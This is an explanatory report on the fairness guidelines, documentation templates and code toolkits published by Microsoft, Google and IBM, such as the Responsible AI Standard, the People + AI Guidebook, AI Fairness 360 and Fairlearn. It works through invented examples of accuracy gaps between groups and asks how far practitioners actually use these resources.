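# Responsible-AI guidelines and toolkits from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and whether practitioners use them

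## What have Microsoft, Google and IBM published, and what counts as using it?

Responsible AI is the technology industry's name for the effort to build AI systems that treat people fairly, work reliably, respect privacy and leave someone accountable for the results. The large companies began writing down what this involves around 2018. Google (2025) dates its AI Principles to that year, IBM released a free code library for detecting bias in September 2018, and Microsoft's first internal rulebook took effect in autumn 2019. The companies have since released much more, nearly all of it free. They write mostly for practitioners: the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build AI products.

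Fairness is a main aim of this material, largely because machine-learning models are programs that pick up their behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from hand-written instructions. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* traces unwanted bias to training data in which labels record somebody's prejudice or some groups appear too rarely or too often. If a firm's managers have promoted few women, a model that learns from their decisions will tend to learn the same pattern.

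It is hard to establish whether practitioners use these resources, because "using" a guideline can mean anything from having heard of it to having rebuilt a product in response to it.

### Rules, guidelines, templates and code

Some of the resources are internal rules that a company has made public. Microsoft (2022) released version 2 of its *Responsible AI Standard* in June of that year. It sets seventeen goals for the company's AI systems and, under most of them, lists numbered requirements that Microsoft's product teams must meet. Following them is voluntary for anyone outside the company.

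Design guidelines are advice on how an AI product should behave towards its users. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) is an example: six chapters, each with a worksheet, that take user-experience designers and product managers from finding a problem worth solving with AI to handling the system's errors. (PAIR, short for People + AI Research, is a group inside Google.)

Documentation templates are forms to fill in. A model card, a format proposed by Google researchers, is a short document stating what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, completing one takes "substantial time and effort", often with separate evaluations on different subsets of the data. IBM's counterpart is the FactSheet, modeled on the declaration of conformity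 a supplier uses to vouch for a product. Microsoft (2022) has published its Impact Assessment Template, which its own teams complete early in a system's development.

The published material also includes code, such as IBM's fairness toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which began as a summer project in 2018. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), such toolkits usually offer fairness metrics, which quantify unwanted bias in data or in a model, and mitigation algorithms, which are meant to reduce it.

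A company may also recommend one resource in another. In the Standard, Microsoft recommends that teams use Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit that started at Microsoft Research, "if appropriate for the system". Teams are not required to use it and could follow the Standard in full without installing it, so the number of installations does not show how many teams follow the Standard.

These are the main items and their state in late 2026, or at the latest date for which there is a record:

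| Company | Item | First published | Kind | Intended reader | Still maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI Principles | 2018 | Rules | Google's product and research teams | Yes, in force in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard | 2019 internally, 2022 publicly | Rules | Microsoft's product teams | Yes, rewritten in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction | 2019 | Design guideline | Teams designing AI products | Online, no revision date |
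| Google | People + AI Guidebook | 2019 | Design guideline | Designers, product managers | Online, revised in 2021 and again by 2024 |
| IBM | FactSheets | 2018 | Documentation template | Suppliers and customers of AI services | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Impact Assessment Template | 2022 | Documentation template | Microsoft's product teams | Public edition dates from 2022 |
| Microsoft | Transparency Notes | By 2022 | Documentation | Microsoft's customers | Yes, new templates in 2026 |
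| Google | Model Card Toolkit | 2020 | Code that helps fill in model cards | Developers | No, archived in September 2024 |
| IBM | AI Fairness 360 | 2018 | Fairness toolkit | Data scientists, engineers | Barely, last known release April 2024 |
| Google | What-If Tool | 2018 | Fairness toolkit | People testing a model without writing code | Barely, last known release October 2021 |
| Microsoft, now a community project | Fairlearn | 2018 | Fairness toolkit | Data scientists, developers | Yes, release in June 2026 |

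The companies' guidelines are better maintained than most of their toolkit code. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a re-engineered Standard with one chapter on developing AI and another on deploying other firms' AI applications. The Standard now has core requirements and extra ones for particular cases, such as AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. No full text of this version appears to be public, so outsiders still work from the 2022 wording. Microsoft's documentation has also moved, and its *Principles and approach* page lists Transparency Notes, which describe for customers what a service does and what its limits are. At Google, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) presents the AI Principles as something the company still applies to its products and research.

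It is harder to tell how current the design guidelines are. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page offers eighteen guidelines and a workbook for choosing among them, but no revision date. The welcome page of Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) gives May 2021 as the last update, but Google calls the Guidebook "recently updated" in *People-centered AI*, a notice for a 2024 conference session.

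Of these toolkits, Fairlearn is the one in active development. Its page on piwheels, an index of Python packages, lists version 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026. A June 2025 copy of piwheels' *aif360* page, which covers IBM's toolkit, shows nothing newer than April 2024. The *aif360* page on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists two code changes in a year. For Google's What-If Tool, RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* page gives October 2021 as the latest release, although Ecosyste.ms logged a code change as late as September 2024. Development of the Model Card Toolkit has stopped. In *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, the GitHub user codesue announced that Google was handing the project to a community group that would depend on outside contributions. According to Ecosyste.ms, the last code change came in July 2023, and the owner made the project read-only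 fourteen months later.

A library can keep working for years without a new release, so these dates don't show that people have stopped using the code. But an old release is more awkward to start using. AIF360's installation notes, for example, cover Python 3.8 to 3.11, and its developers don't support newer versions.

### What can go wrong, and for whom

"Unfair" covers several different complaints about AI, and no single resource deals equally well with all of them.

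An allocation harm occurs when a system distributes loans, jobs, care or other opportunities unequally between groups. For example, a model that a school uses to assign free tutoring might pass over struggling pupils from immigrant families more often than other pupils who struggle just as much.

A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, even if the system isn't allocating anything. Dictation software is a common example. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022), the post that announced the 2022 Standard, cites a March 2020 academic study of speech-to-text products from across the industry, which found that error rates for some Black and African American speakers were nearly double those for white speakers. Microsoft reviewed its own pre-release testing and concluded that it had not properly covered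 how differently people from different backgrounds and regions speak.

An output causes representational harm when it stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. For example, an image generator asked for ten pictures of a surgeon might produce ten men. This is a harm even if nobody loses a job over it and the pictures are excellent. Microsoft acknowledges in the Standard that methods for reducing this kind of harm are less advanced, and Fairlearn's developers concentrate on harms of allocation and quality of service.

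One product can cause more than one of these harms. A speech recogniser that transcribes some people's speech inaccurately gives them poor service, and if an employer uses the transcripts to screen job applicants, those people can also lose out on work.

How could a company test a product and not notice that it fails one group? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy for each group, weighted by each group's share of the test examples. Imagine a test set of 1,000 voice clips, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and a recogniser that gets 95% of A's clips right and 70% of B's:

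overall accuracy = (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.70) = 0.925

Group B's error rate is 30%, six times group A's, even though the overall accuracy of 92.5% looks respectable. If the testers had collected no clips from group B, they would have reported 95% and could not have seen the problem. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about its research tools, says more generally that single numbers such as overall accuracy do little to show for whom a model is likely to fail.

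Breaking the results down by group helps only if the testers pick the right groups. Suppose the users include equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women. The recogniser is right 80% of the time for young men and older women, and 100% of the time for older men and young women. Its average accuracy is 90% for each sex and each age group, so a team that checks sex and age separately will miss these differences. A demographic group can therefore be a combination of characteristics as well as a single one, and Microsoft requires its teams to consider both.

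### Awareness, consultation, application, effect

This report separates four levels of use. Awareness means a practitioner has heard of a resource. Consultation means they have read it for a specific task. Application means they have done what it says, for instance by computing a fairness metric or completing a model card. Effect means the product changed as a result.

In a hypothetical team that sells the tutoring model to schools, the product manager is only aware of Fairlearn. He heard about it in a conference talk and could say roughly what it does, but he has never opened the documentation. The designer has consulted the Guidebook without applying it. She was unsure what a teacher should see when the model misjudges a pupil, so she read the chapter on errors. She found it sensible but kept her original screen because the release was a week away.

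The data scientist goes further and runs Fairlearn on the model. It shows that the model identifies 80% of the struggling pupils who speak the school's language at home, and 60% of those who don't. She puts the chart on a slide, but the meeting overruns and the team ships the model unchanged. She has applied the toolkit, but it has made no difference to the pupils. For it to have an effect, the team would have had to act on the gap, for example by retraining the model on better data, changing the cut-off for offering help, or holding the product back.

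People don't always reach these levels in order. An engineer who joins the team later may inherit a script that runs a Fairlearn check every night, and so apply a toolkit whose name she doesn't know. Applying a toolkit without effect isn't always a failure, since the data scientist might have found no gap worth closing. An effect also isn't always an improvement, because a team can shrink the difference it measured and make the model worse in a way it didn't measure.

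A team can also apply only part of a company's guidelines. Microsoft lists nine requirements under its quality-of-service goal, from identifying the groups at risk to telling customers about differences that remain, and it recommends the Fairlearn toolkit for two of them. A team that only runs Fairlearn has done a fairly small part of what Microsoft asks.

### What each kind of study can observe

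Surveys are best at measuring awareness, because researchers can easily ask hundreds of people whether they recognise the name Fairlearn. For consultation and application, researchers have only the respondent's word. The data scientist with the slide would answer yes to "Have you used a fairness toolkit?", and quite possibly the product manager would too. The results also depend heavily on who answers. Deng and colleagues advertised a survey partly in online communities devoted to machine learning and fairness. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 finished at least one section and 21 finished the whole survey. Such a sample can show what practitioners who already care about fairness find difficult, but not what share of all practitioners know the toolkits.

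Interviews let researchers ask what a designer did after reading a chapter of guidance and why she left the screen unchanged, so they are the main source on consultation and on people's reasons. They can also provide accounts of the guidance's effect, but these depend on people's memory and how frank they are about their employer. Interviewers may also have a stake in the findings. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) studied Google's Guidebook, and four of its five authors list Google Research as an affiliation, which gave them good access but also an interest in the result.

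Deng and colleagues noted that two earlier toolkit studies had relied on surveys and after-the-fact interviews, and so had not covered the trouble practitioners run into while doing a task. People often cannot recall where they went wrong, or never knew. The team therefore ran a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work. Forty-one practitioners responded to the recruitment message and eleven completed every phase. Each built a model to direct tutoring to school pupils, then spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360 before choosing one and writing code with it.

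An observer in that position can directly watch participants consult and apply the toolkit, and can see where they misread it. She can't see whether they would have opened it on an ordinary working day, because she gave it to them. All eleven participants were, by design, new to fairness toolkits, so the study provides little evidence about experienced users. It also involved no real product, so it provides no evidence of effect.

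In repository mining, researchers search the code and change history of software projects, usually on GitHub, to find which projects load a toolkit and where they call its functions. This is good evidence of application. Researchers can collect it without anyone's cooperation, on a scale that no interviewer could match, and the change history gives dates. But most commercial code is private. A public project that loads AIF360 may be a student's homework, and a line that loads a library doesn't prove that anyone looked at the result. GitHub's popularity figures are weaker evidence, closer to awareness than to application, because people can star a project without using it. Design guidelines leave hardly any trace in code. A designer could redraw a whole screen on the Guidebook's advice, and the code might not mention it.

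The companies also publish their own counts, such as how many products they reviewed or how many employees they trained. They can observe their own teams, which outsiders mostly can't, but they have an interest in the numbers looking good. A completed review is evidence that a team applied a rule. To show that the review improved the product, someone would need to compare the product before and after, and have reason to think the review made the difference.

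## What do the companies' rules and design guidelines say about fairness?

Of the three companies, Microsoft has published the most detailed rules on fairness. The latest public version of its Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, has seventeen goals. Three of them concern fairness, and they contain twenty-five requirements in total. Google's AI Principles now include only three words about bias.

### Which systems Microsoft's fairness goals cover

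Goal F1 deals with quality-of-service harm, F2 with allocation harm, and F3 with representational harm, which Microsoft calls "stereotyping, demeaning, and erasing outputs". One product can fall under all three goals.

F1 applies when a system might serve some demographic groups better than others and Microsoft could remedy the difference by building the system differently. There is some room for argument about whether the second condition is met. If a voice assistant fails for rural users because their broadband keeps dropping, a team might blame the broadband, but an engineer could reply that a version running on the phone itself would fix the problem.

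Microsoft's F2 rule applies to systems whose outputs directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. It clearly covers a model that assigns school tutoring, but it may not cover one that advises judges on bail, since criminal justice isn't on the list. Microsoft would deal with the bail model under a different rule, which requires teams to report any system that could affect someone's legal status or rights. They report it as a "Sensitive Use" to the Office of Responsible AI, which oversees these rules. Teams would have to report most F2 systems too, because the definition of a Sensitive Use also includes access to credit, jobs, healthcare and the other areas on the F2 list.

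F3 has the widest scope. It applies to any system whose outputs describe or depict people, cultures or society, including practically every chatbot and image generator.

A product team works out which goals apply by filling in the Impact Assessment Template. For each intended use, Microsoft asks the team to name the people who could be affected under each fairness goal and the demographic groups it is prioritising, and to describe how each group might be affected. Later in the form, the team says whether each goal applies. It has to explain why if a fairness goal doesn't apply, and must complete all the requirements under any that does. At a minimum, the product manager checks that the form is complete, and the team needs its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team has to update the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

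Microsoft's guide to the form (2022) offers some help with choosing groups. It defines marginalised groups as those who may have an atypical or unfair experience if a team ignores their needs and context. Examples include children, elderly people, indigenous peoples and religious minorities. Microsoft provides no fixed list because the relevant groups depend on where the product will be sold and what it is for.

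The guide also works through an invented hospital system. The system predicts how long surgery patients will stay, and staff use the predictions to allocate beds. Patients on low incomes may have gone home early in the past because they couldn't afford to stay. A model trained on their records could predict short stays for similar patients even when they are seriously ill, and so reduce their access to a bed. The fictional team considers both F1 and F2 for this harm and settles on F2, because the purpose of the system is to allocate healthcare. (Elsewhere in the guide, Microsoft states that quality-of-service harm doesn't apply to this system at all, so even its own example is a little unsettled.)

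The choice of goal matters here because a test of accuracy could miss the problem. If poorer patients did leave early, a model that predicts early departures for them is accurate on the hospital's past records. A team that compares how often patients from different income groups get beds, as F2 requires, is more likely to notice the problem.

### The steps under each goal

F1 and F2 each have nine requirements, in nearly the same order. F3 has seven and leaves out several of the steps that would let someone else check the team's judgement.

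| Step | F1: quality of service | F2: allocation | F3: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and prioritise groups at risk, including combinations of characteristics | Required | Required | Required |
| Check that data sets include those groups, and collect data to fill gaps | Required | Required | No such step |
| Plan the evaluation | Parts of the system to test, metrics and test data | Same as F1 | Parts of the system to test and a plan |
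| Set release criteria | Any minimum performance for all groups, and a maximum gap between groups | A maximum gap between the rates at which groups receive the resource | None |
| Evaluate the system | Against the criteria | Against the criteria | According to the plan |
| Reconsider the design | To raise groups below the minimum and shrink gaps | To shrink gaps | To make harmful outputs less likely |
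| Consult an attorney about trade-offs | Required | Required | No such step |
| Document justifiable factors behind what remains | Required | Required | No such step |
| Record results and decide how often to repeat the evaluation | Required | Required | Required |
| Publish information for customers | Groups that may miss the minimum, gaps that may exceed the maximum, and justifiable factors | Any remaining gaps, and justifiable factors | The risks to the groups |

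Reconsidering the design can mean changing the training data, the features (the model's inputs), the training algorithm, or the objective function (the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes).

Microsoft also lists recommendations, which teams can decline, and these include many of the measures that would bring in outside knowledge. For F1 and F2, for example, Microsoft suggests that teams talk to members of the groups at risk and to specialists in the field. For F1 it also mentions the "Community Jury" technique, a structured discussion with people affected by a product. So a team can satisfy every requirement without speaking to anyone from the groups it has identified. The recommended guidance on recording people's age, gender identity and ancestry is for North America, and Microsoft names no equivalent for other regions.

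### A speech recogniser under F1

Suppose a team is building dictation software for Britain. It has identified three groups: speakers from southern England, speakers from Scotland, and people who speak English as a second language. Its metric is the percentage of words that the software transcribes correctly. The team sets a floor of 90% for every group and a maximum gap of 3 percentage points, then runs its tests and gets these (invented) results:

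| Group | Words correct | Meets the 90% floor? | Points behind the best-served group | Within the 3-point maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England | 95% | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Scotland | 91% | Yes | 4 | No |
| English as a second language | 88% | No | 7 | No |

Results for second-language speakers are below the minimum level, and results for both they and Scottish speakers are too far behind those for southern English speakers. A team that had set only a minimum would have accepted the results for Scottish speakers. Microsoft's wording seems to make the minimum optional, because teams document "any" minimum level but must document a maximum gap.

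The team also had to make several choices that Microsoft leaves open. For example, it measured each gap from the best-served group. If it had measured from the average of the three groups, about 91.3%, the Scottish speakers would have been well within the limit.

If the team had used a relative gap instead of an absolute one, the result would have depended on whether it counted correct words or mistakes. The software gets about 4% fewer words right for Scottish speakers than for southern English speakers (91 per hundred against 95), but 80% more words wrong (9 per hundred against 5). With a maximum relative gap of 10%, the software would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

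The amount of test data also matters, and F1 sets no minimum. If the 88% came from only 500 words, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 91%, so the team couldn't be confident that second-language speakers were below the floor. With 10,000 words, the range would be roughly 87.4% to 88.6%, which is clearly below the floor. Both ranges understate the real uncertainty, because the software will repeatedly mishear a speaker whose accent confuses it.

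But teams have the most freedom in choosing the thresholds, because Microsoft lets each team set its own. With a floor of 85% and a maximum gap of 8 points, all three groups would have passed without any improvement to the software. It is reasonable not to impose one number on the whole company, since an error rate that is merely annoying in dictated shopping lists would be dangerous in dictated prescriptions. Still, saying that a product met its fairness criteria means very little to someone who doesn't know what the criteria were.

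Suppose the team keeps its stricter thresholds and therefore has to reconsider the design. It records more Scottish and second-language speakers and retrains the model. The new results are 95% for southern English speakers, 93% for Scottish speakers and 91% for second-language speakers. Every group meets the minimum and the Scottish speakers are within the limit, but second-language speakers are still 4 points behind the southern English.

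The team could close the gap quickly by making the software worse for the southern English, at 94%, and F1 doesn't rule this out. Microsoft acknowledges that reducing differences between groups may appear to affect a system's performance and that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". It tells the team to consult its attorney on the approach, including how to identify and document the trade-offs, but gives engineers no method for making them. Microsoft doesn't explain in the Standard why this is a lawyer's job. One likely reason is that adjusting a model by sex or ancestry can raise questions under discrimination law, especially in hiring or lending. Another might be that a written record of known disparities could hurt the company in a lawsuit.

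Next the team looks for justifiable factors behind the gap. Microsoft's examples are background noise for speech recognition and image resolution for facial recognition. The team finds that its second-language speakers recorded their clips in noisier places, and that the gap is only 2 points among equally quiet clips. It writes down that noise accounts for about half of the gap.

Noise can explain the difference without justifying it, but Microsoft uses the word "justifiable" for both. If the clips were noisy because of how the team collected them, the real gap between users may be smaller than the test suggested. If second-language speakers more often dictate from warehouses and kitchens, they'll get worse service every day, and the team could address this by training the model on noisy speech.

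Finally, the team publishes the remaining gap and the explanation about noise for its customers. For a platform service, which other firms build into their own products, the team puts this information in a Transparency Note.

F1 does not forbid a team from releasing software with a gap above the team's own maximum, even though Microsoft calls the thresholds "Responsible Release Criteria". For some other goals, such as human oversight, Microsoft requires a team that misses its criteria to agree a plan with its reviewers for managing the shortfall. F1 has no such requirement, though general rules elsewhere in the Standard partly make up for this. Teams must make a plan when a system no longer meets its targets, and they must escalate unresolved issues to the Office of Responsible AI.

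Under F1, teams publish the gaps that may exceed a maximum they set themselves. A team that sets a high maximum therefore has fewer gaps to publish than one that sets a low maximum, even if their products perform identically. Teams must also publish evidence of overall accuracy for every AI system, but an overall figure can hide poor results for a particular group. F2 is stricter because teams must publish any remaining difference, whether or not it exceeds the target.

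### Equal rates under F2

Under F2, the team sets a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource, but no minimum performance level. This makes the goal simpler to test but harder to interpret.

A hypothetical school has 60 tutoring places and 200 pupils. Of the 100 pupils who speak the school's language at home, 20 are struggling. Of the 100 who speak another language at home, 40 are.

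Suppose the school gives 30 places to each half of its pupils. Both groups then receive tutoring at a rate of 30%, so the difference is zero, but at least 10 struggling pupils who speak another language at home go without a tutor, while at least 10 pupils who are coping well get one. If the school instead gives a place to every struggling pupil, the rates are 20% and 40%. Most people would consider this allocation fairer, but the difference of 20 points is far above the limit for a team that had set a maximum of 5.

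Microsoft's rules let the team avoid this problem by documenting the difference in need as a justifiable factor. That seems right for tutoring, but less so in other cases. A lender could point to a difference in average income between two groups, or an employer to a difference in years of experience, and some of those differences result from past discrimination. Microsoft gives no examples of justifiable factors under F2, so the team, presumably with its attorney, has to decide which explanations are good enough.

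Comparing rates has a large advantage in that the team doesn't need to know who deserved the resource. In the invented hospital, what patients could afford had distorted the records of past stays, so any metric that treated those records as the truth would be distorted too. Comparing the rates at which groups get beds would still reveal a difference between them.

### No numbers under F3

The hospital system could also cause representational harm. According to Microsoft, classifying every patient as male or female would erase other gender identities. The guide's other example is image-captioning software that uses the caption "CEO" only for white men.

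Under F3, a team identifies the groups at risk, writes a plan for testing the system, carries it out, and reconsiders the design based on the results. The team doesn't have to set numerical criteria, so it could complete the evaluation step by trying either twenty prompts on its image generator or twenty thousand. Microsoft does recommend some methods, including CheckList, which systematically tests language software with many small variations on a sentence, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. It also recommends that teams give users a way to report problems, which amounts to accepting that some harmful outputs will get through.

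It is hard to say what the right number would be. If an image generator produces ten surgeons, perhaps five should be women, or perhaps the proportion should match the profession, which varies by country. A caption can also demean someone with a single word, which counting men and women would not detect. Microsoft's restraint is understandable, since the company itself says that methods for reducing this harm are less advanced.

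F3 is the fairness goal with the fewest specifics, so a team can hardly fail it, whereas a team that misses its own threshold under F1 at least leaves a record of the failure. This has become more important since Microsoft released the Standard in June 2022. ChatGPT came out five months later, and products that generate text and images about people, which fall under F3, are now common.

### One guideline in eighteen

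Microsoft's researchers introduced the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction in a 2019 paper at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The guidelines synthesize more than twenty years of research. The researchers were responding to practitioners who found AI unusually ambiguous to design for. Microsoft quotes one who told them, "There aren't any real rules and we don't have a lot of tools."

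One of Microsoft's eighteen guidelines, Guideline 6, deals directly with bias. In it, Microsoft tells designers to make sure that a system's language and behaviour don't reinforce unfair stereotypes and biases. A short note adds that bias can enter through the way people collect data, train and test models, and make assumptions about users. Designers are to treat the guideline as "a reminder to plan for identifying, testing, and mitigating fairness harms".

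Microsoft illustrates fairness with an *Android* example from June 2019, in which someone types a word beginning with "h" and the phone's predictive keyboard suggests pronouns of more than one gender. The example is good for designers because it shows what a fairer product looks like on the screen. It is also an easy case, because offering both "he" and "her" takes almost no effort and nobody has to decide which groups to measure or how large a difference to tolerate.

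A neighbouring Microsoft guideline is closely related to fairness but doesn't use the word. Under it, teams should deliver an experience that users would expect "given their social and cultural context". A team could reasonably apply this to forms of address or humour, and might catch some problems that it would miss by looking only for stereotypes.

The British dictation software doesn't clearly fall under Guideline 6, because transcribing second-language speakers inaccurately is a failure of service and doesn't obviously reinforce a stereotype. But the tools Microsoft links to from the guideline are for investigating differences in performance between groups. They are Fairlearn and Error Analysis, which finds the cases in which a model fails most often. A designer who followed the links would therefore discover the 88%, but the tools would be a poor fit for someone worried about demeaning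 chatbot replies. In the Standard, Microsoft recommends neither tool for stereotyping.

The guidelines are also optional by design. Microsoft's *HAX Workbook*, a spreadsheet for planning how to implement them, first has the team select which of the eighteen are relevant. The team then estimates in "T-shirt sizes" how much work each will take, and sets priorities by weighing the effect on users against cost. This is sensible for most of the guidelines, since few products need all eighteen at once. It is riskier for bias, because if the team judges the effect by thinking of the typical user, a problem that affects one user in ten will look small.

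In the Standard, Microsoft recommends the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction under human oversight, making systems intelligible, and handling failures, but surprisingly not under any of the three fairness goals. A team that relied on the Standard to decide when to open the guidelines would therefore never be directed to them for Guideline 6.

### Google's Guidebook: start with the data

Google's People + AI Guidebook treats fairness mainly as a matter of collecting the right data. Google PAIR's *Data Collection* chapter has a section, "Commit to fairness", that describes four ways a system can fail its users. Three are close to the harms in Microsoft's Standard. "Representational harm" has the same name in both, "opportunity denial" is roughly allocation harm, and "disproportionate product failure" is quality-of-service harm.

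The Guidebook's other category, "harm by disadvantage", has no exact match at Microsoft. It occurs when a system infers an unfavourable link between people's demographic characteristics and their behaviour or interests. For example, an app might conclude from a customer's age and neighbourhood that she would only be interested in high-interest loans. The app may work well for her and hasn't refused her anything, but it has made an unflattering guess about her.

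Google PAIR says there is no standard definition of fairness and that a model's fairness may depend on the situation. To reduce bias in a dataset, it suggests using data that applies to different groups of users and considering bias in how people collect and evaluate data.

The most useful advice is that training data may need to differ from the population. Google PAIR suggests that making speech recognition work equally well for everyone in the United States might require half of the training data to come from non-native English speakers, even though they are a minority. A model trained on a sample that mirrored the population would have far fewer examples of non-native speech and would tend to learn it less well. Without this advice, a designer could easily assume that a representative sample is the fair one.

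For the British dictation team, then, the Guidebook leads to much the same remedy as F1, which is to record more second-language speakers. It is less help in deciding when they have recorded enough. Equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal accuracy, especially if one group's accents vary more than the other's, and the section on fairness sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. Google PAIR suggests exploring the data with its What-If Tool and with Facets, a tool for visualising datasets. It also warns that the Guidebook is not exhaustive on fairness and refers readers to Google's separate Responsible AI Practices and an online course.

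On the second step, Google PAIR's Guidebook covers habits that introduce bias before training begins. For example, a fitness app that recommends goals to people of all abilities shouldn't learn only from data about the young and healthy. The Guidebook asks teams planning data collection to check whether the phrasing of a question affects the answer and whether the labels include all the necessary options. A designer or product manager can answer these questions without being able to code, which suits the Guidebook's intended readers.

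The same chapter contains advice that makes fairness harder to check. To compare results between groups, a team has to know who belongs to which group. But for privacy reasons, Google PAIR tells teams to consider whether their data includes protected characteristics, or anything that could be used to infer them, and suggests seeing a lawyer before collecting or using such data. Microsoft's teams have the same problem because the Standard requires them to respect privacy controls while examining which groups their data includes. Neither company tells teams what to do if privacy rules prevent them from collecting the information they need.

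It's unclear how prominent this still is in the latest edition of the Guidebook. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a copy on a third-party website that collects design principles, lists five newer principles and credits them to the Guidebook. They concern user autonomy, real-world behaviour, safety, feedback and helpfulness, and none mentions fairness or bias. The closest is the advice to align datasets and models with the way people use AI products, which could lead a team to notice that it had left out a group of users. A designer who read only these principles would not come across fairness, though the chapters beneath them may still cover it. Fairness was never a chapter heading in the earlier editions either.

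### Google's AI Principles, before and after 2025

Google's AI Principles come from higher up in the company and are far more general. In 2018, one of the seven principles was "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". In about sixty words, Google acknowledged that telling fair biases from unfair ones isn't always simple and that the distinction varies between cultures. It said it would seek to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those related to race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief.

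In February 2025 Google replaced the seven principles with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The revised *AI Principles* mention bias at the end of one bullet point under responsible development, which commits Google to design, test and monitor its systems rigorously to limit harm and "avoid unfair bias". The revision omits the earlier list of characteristics and the acknowledgement that people disagree about what counts as unfair.

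Google attributed the revision to how widely people now use AI, the common standards that governments and international bodies have since published, and global competition for leadership in AI. None of these reasons is specifically about bias, so it's unclear whether Google meant to make bias a lower priority or lost the detail while shortening the document.

The change probably makes little difference to how an engineer tests a model. Google called the 2018 principles "concrete standards", but they contained no metric, threshold or procedure for bias, so an engineer couldn't have used them to decide whether 88% was good enough for second-language speakers. The revised text is more practical in one respect, because it mentions testing and monitoring, which the old principle on bias didn't.

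The list of characteristics was useful, though, because an employee who thought a product treated poorer customers badly could have pointed to the word "income" and asked what the team had done about it. Under the revised text, she would first have to persuade her colleagues that income was relevant, and people tend to lose that sort of argument in the week before a launch.

The shorter wording seems to have lasted. ConductAtlas, an automated archive of company policies, still had it in a 24 September 2026 copy on its *Google AI Principles* page and had recorded no changes to the document. In February 2026, Google executives Richardson and King called the principles the company's "north star standards".

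### IBM: a pillar and a set of habits

IBM's statements on fairness are spread over several documents. The most general are its Principles for Trust and Transparency, which IBM applies to how it handles clients' data and develops new technology. Fairness is one of IBM's five "pillars" of trustworthy AI, along with explainability, robustness, transparency and privacy.

*Everyday Ethics for AI*, a booklet by IBM designers Cutler and Pribić, is the company's document most clearly intended for practitioners. It sets out five practices for teams, and one of them, "Minimize bias and improve inclusivity", takes up about eight of the fifty pages. Cutler and Pribić meant the booklet to guide team discussions and daily work, and IBM's online advice on fairness in the same series is similarly practical. IBM advises teams to collect data that represents a diverse population, hold regular reviews to look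 for unintentional bias, and investigate the source of any they find.

IBM uses "bias" here in an unusually broad sense. Its examples of unintentional bias are stereotyping, confirmation bias (noticing mainly the evidence that supports what one already believes) and sunk cost bias (sticking with a plan because one has already spent money on it). The last two are errors in the team's own reasoning and can do damage even when no demographic group is involved, but they are still relevant to fairness. A team that has spent a year on its dictation software has a strong motive to believe that noisy recordings explain the 88%, and a colleague at a scheduled review might question that explanation.

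IBM's advice could improve a team's discussion of the dictation software, and its instruction to trace a bias to its source is similar to Microsoft's requirement that teams document justifiable factors. But holding a review is a much looser commitment than recording a threshold and a result, so two people who attended the same meeting could honestly disagree about whether the team had followed the advice.

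IBM relies on other resources for more exact guidance. Its Responsible Technology and Governance Framework lists the ways it puts its principles and pillars into practice, including an internal governance programme, training courses, commercial products, and open-source toolkits such as AI Fairness 360. A practitioner who wants to know how unfair a particular model is would have to open the toolkit and choose a metric.

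## How do the code toolkits measure and reduce unfairness?

Choosing a fairness metric is harder than computing one. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) counted 71 metrics in IBM's newly released toolkit. A loan model can do well on one metric and badly on another with the same applicants and decisions. Most of the common metrics are simple to calculate and need only three columns of data: what the model predicted for each person, what actually happened, and which group the person belongs to.

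### What goes in and what comes out

To use AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a data scientist loads a table of past cases and specifies the outcome column, which outcome value is favourable, the protected attribute (sex, for example), and which group is "privileged", IBM's term for a group that has historically had the advantage. The toolkit can then compute metrics, with a short explanation of each, on the data alone before a model is trained or on a model's predictions. Its mitigation algorithms return a copy of the data with new weights, edited features or different predictions, so she can compare the same metric before and after.

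IBM also built a web demonstration for people who don't write code. In early mock-ups, users chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes, and one metric from a list of up to five. Bellamy and colleagues learned that this overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because they weren't yet equipped to make those choices. In the released version, users start by choosing one of three datasets, and the page shows them five metrics at once.

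Fairlearn is smaller and concentrates more on measurement. Its main tool, MetricFrame, takes one or more metrics (such as accuracy or the approval rate), the true outcomes, the predictions and the group column. It returns a table showing each metric's value for each group, and the user doesn't have to designate any group as privileged. With several group columns, it gives values for every combination, so a team could discover that a speech recogniser works poorly for young men and older women.

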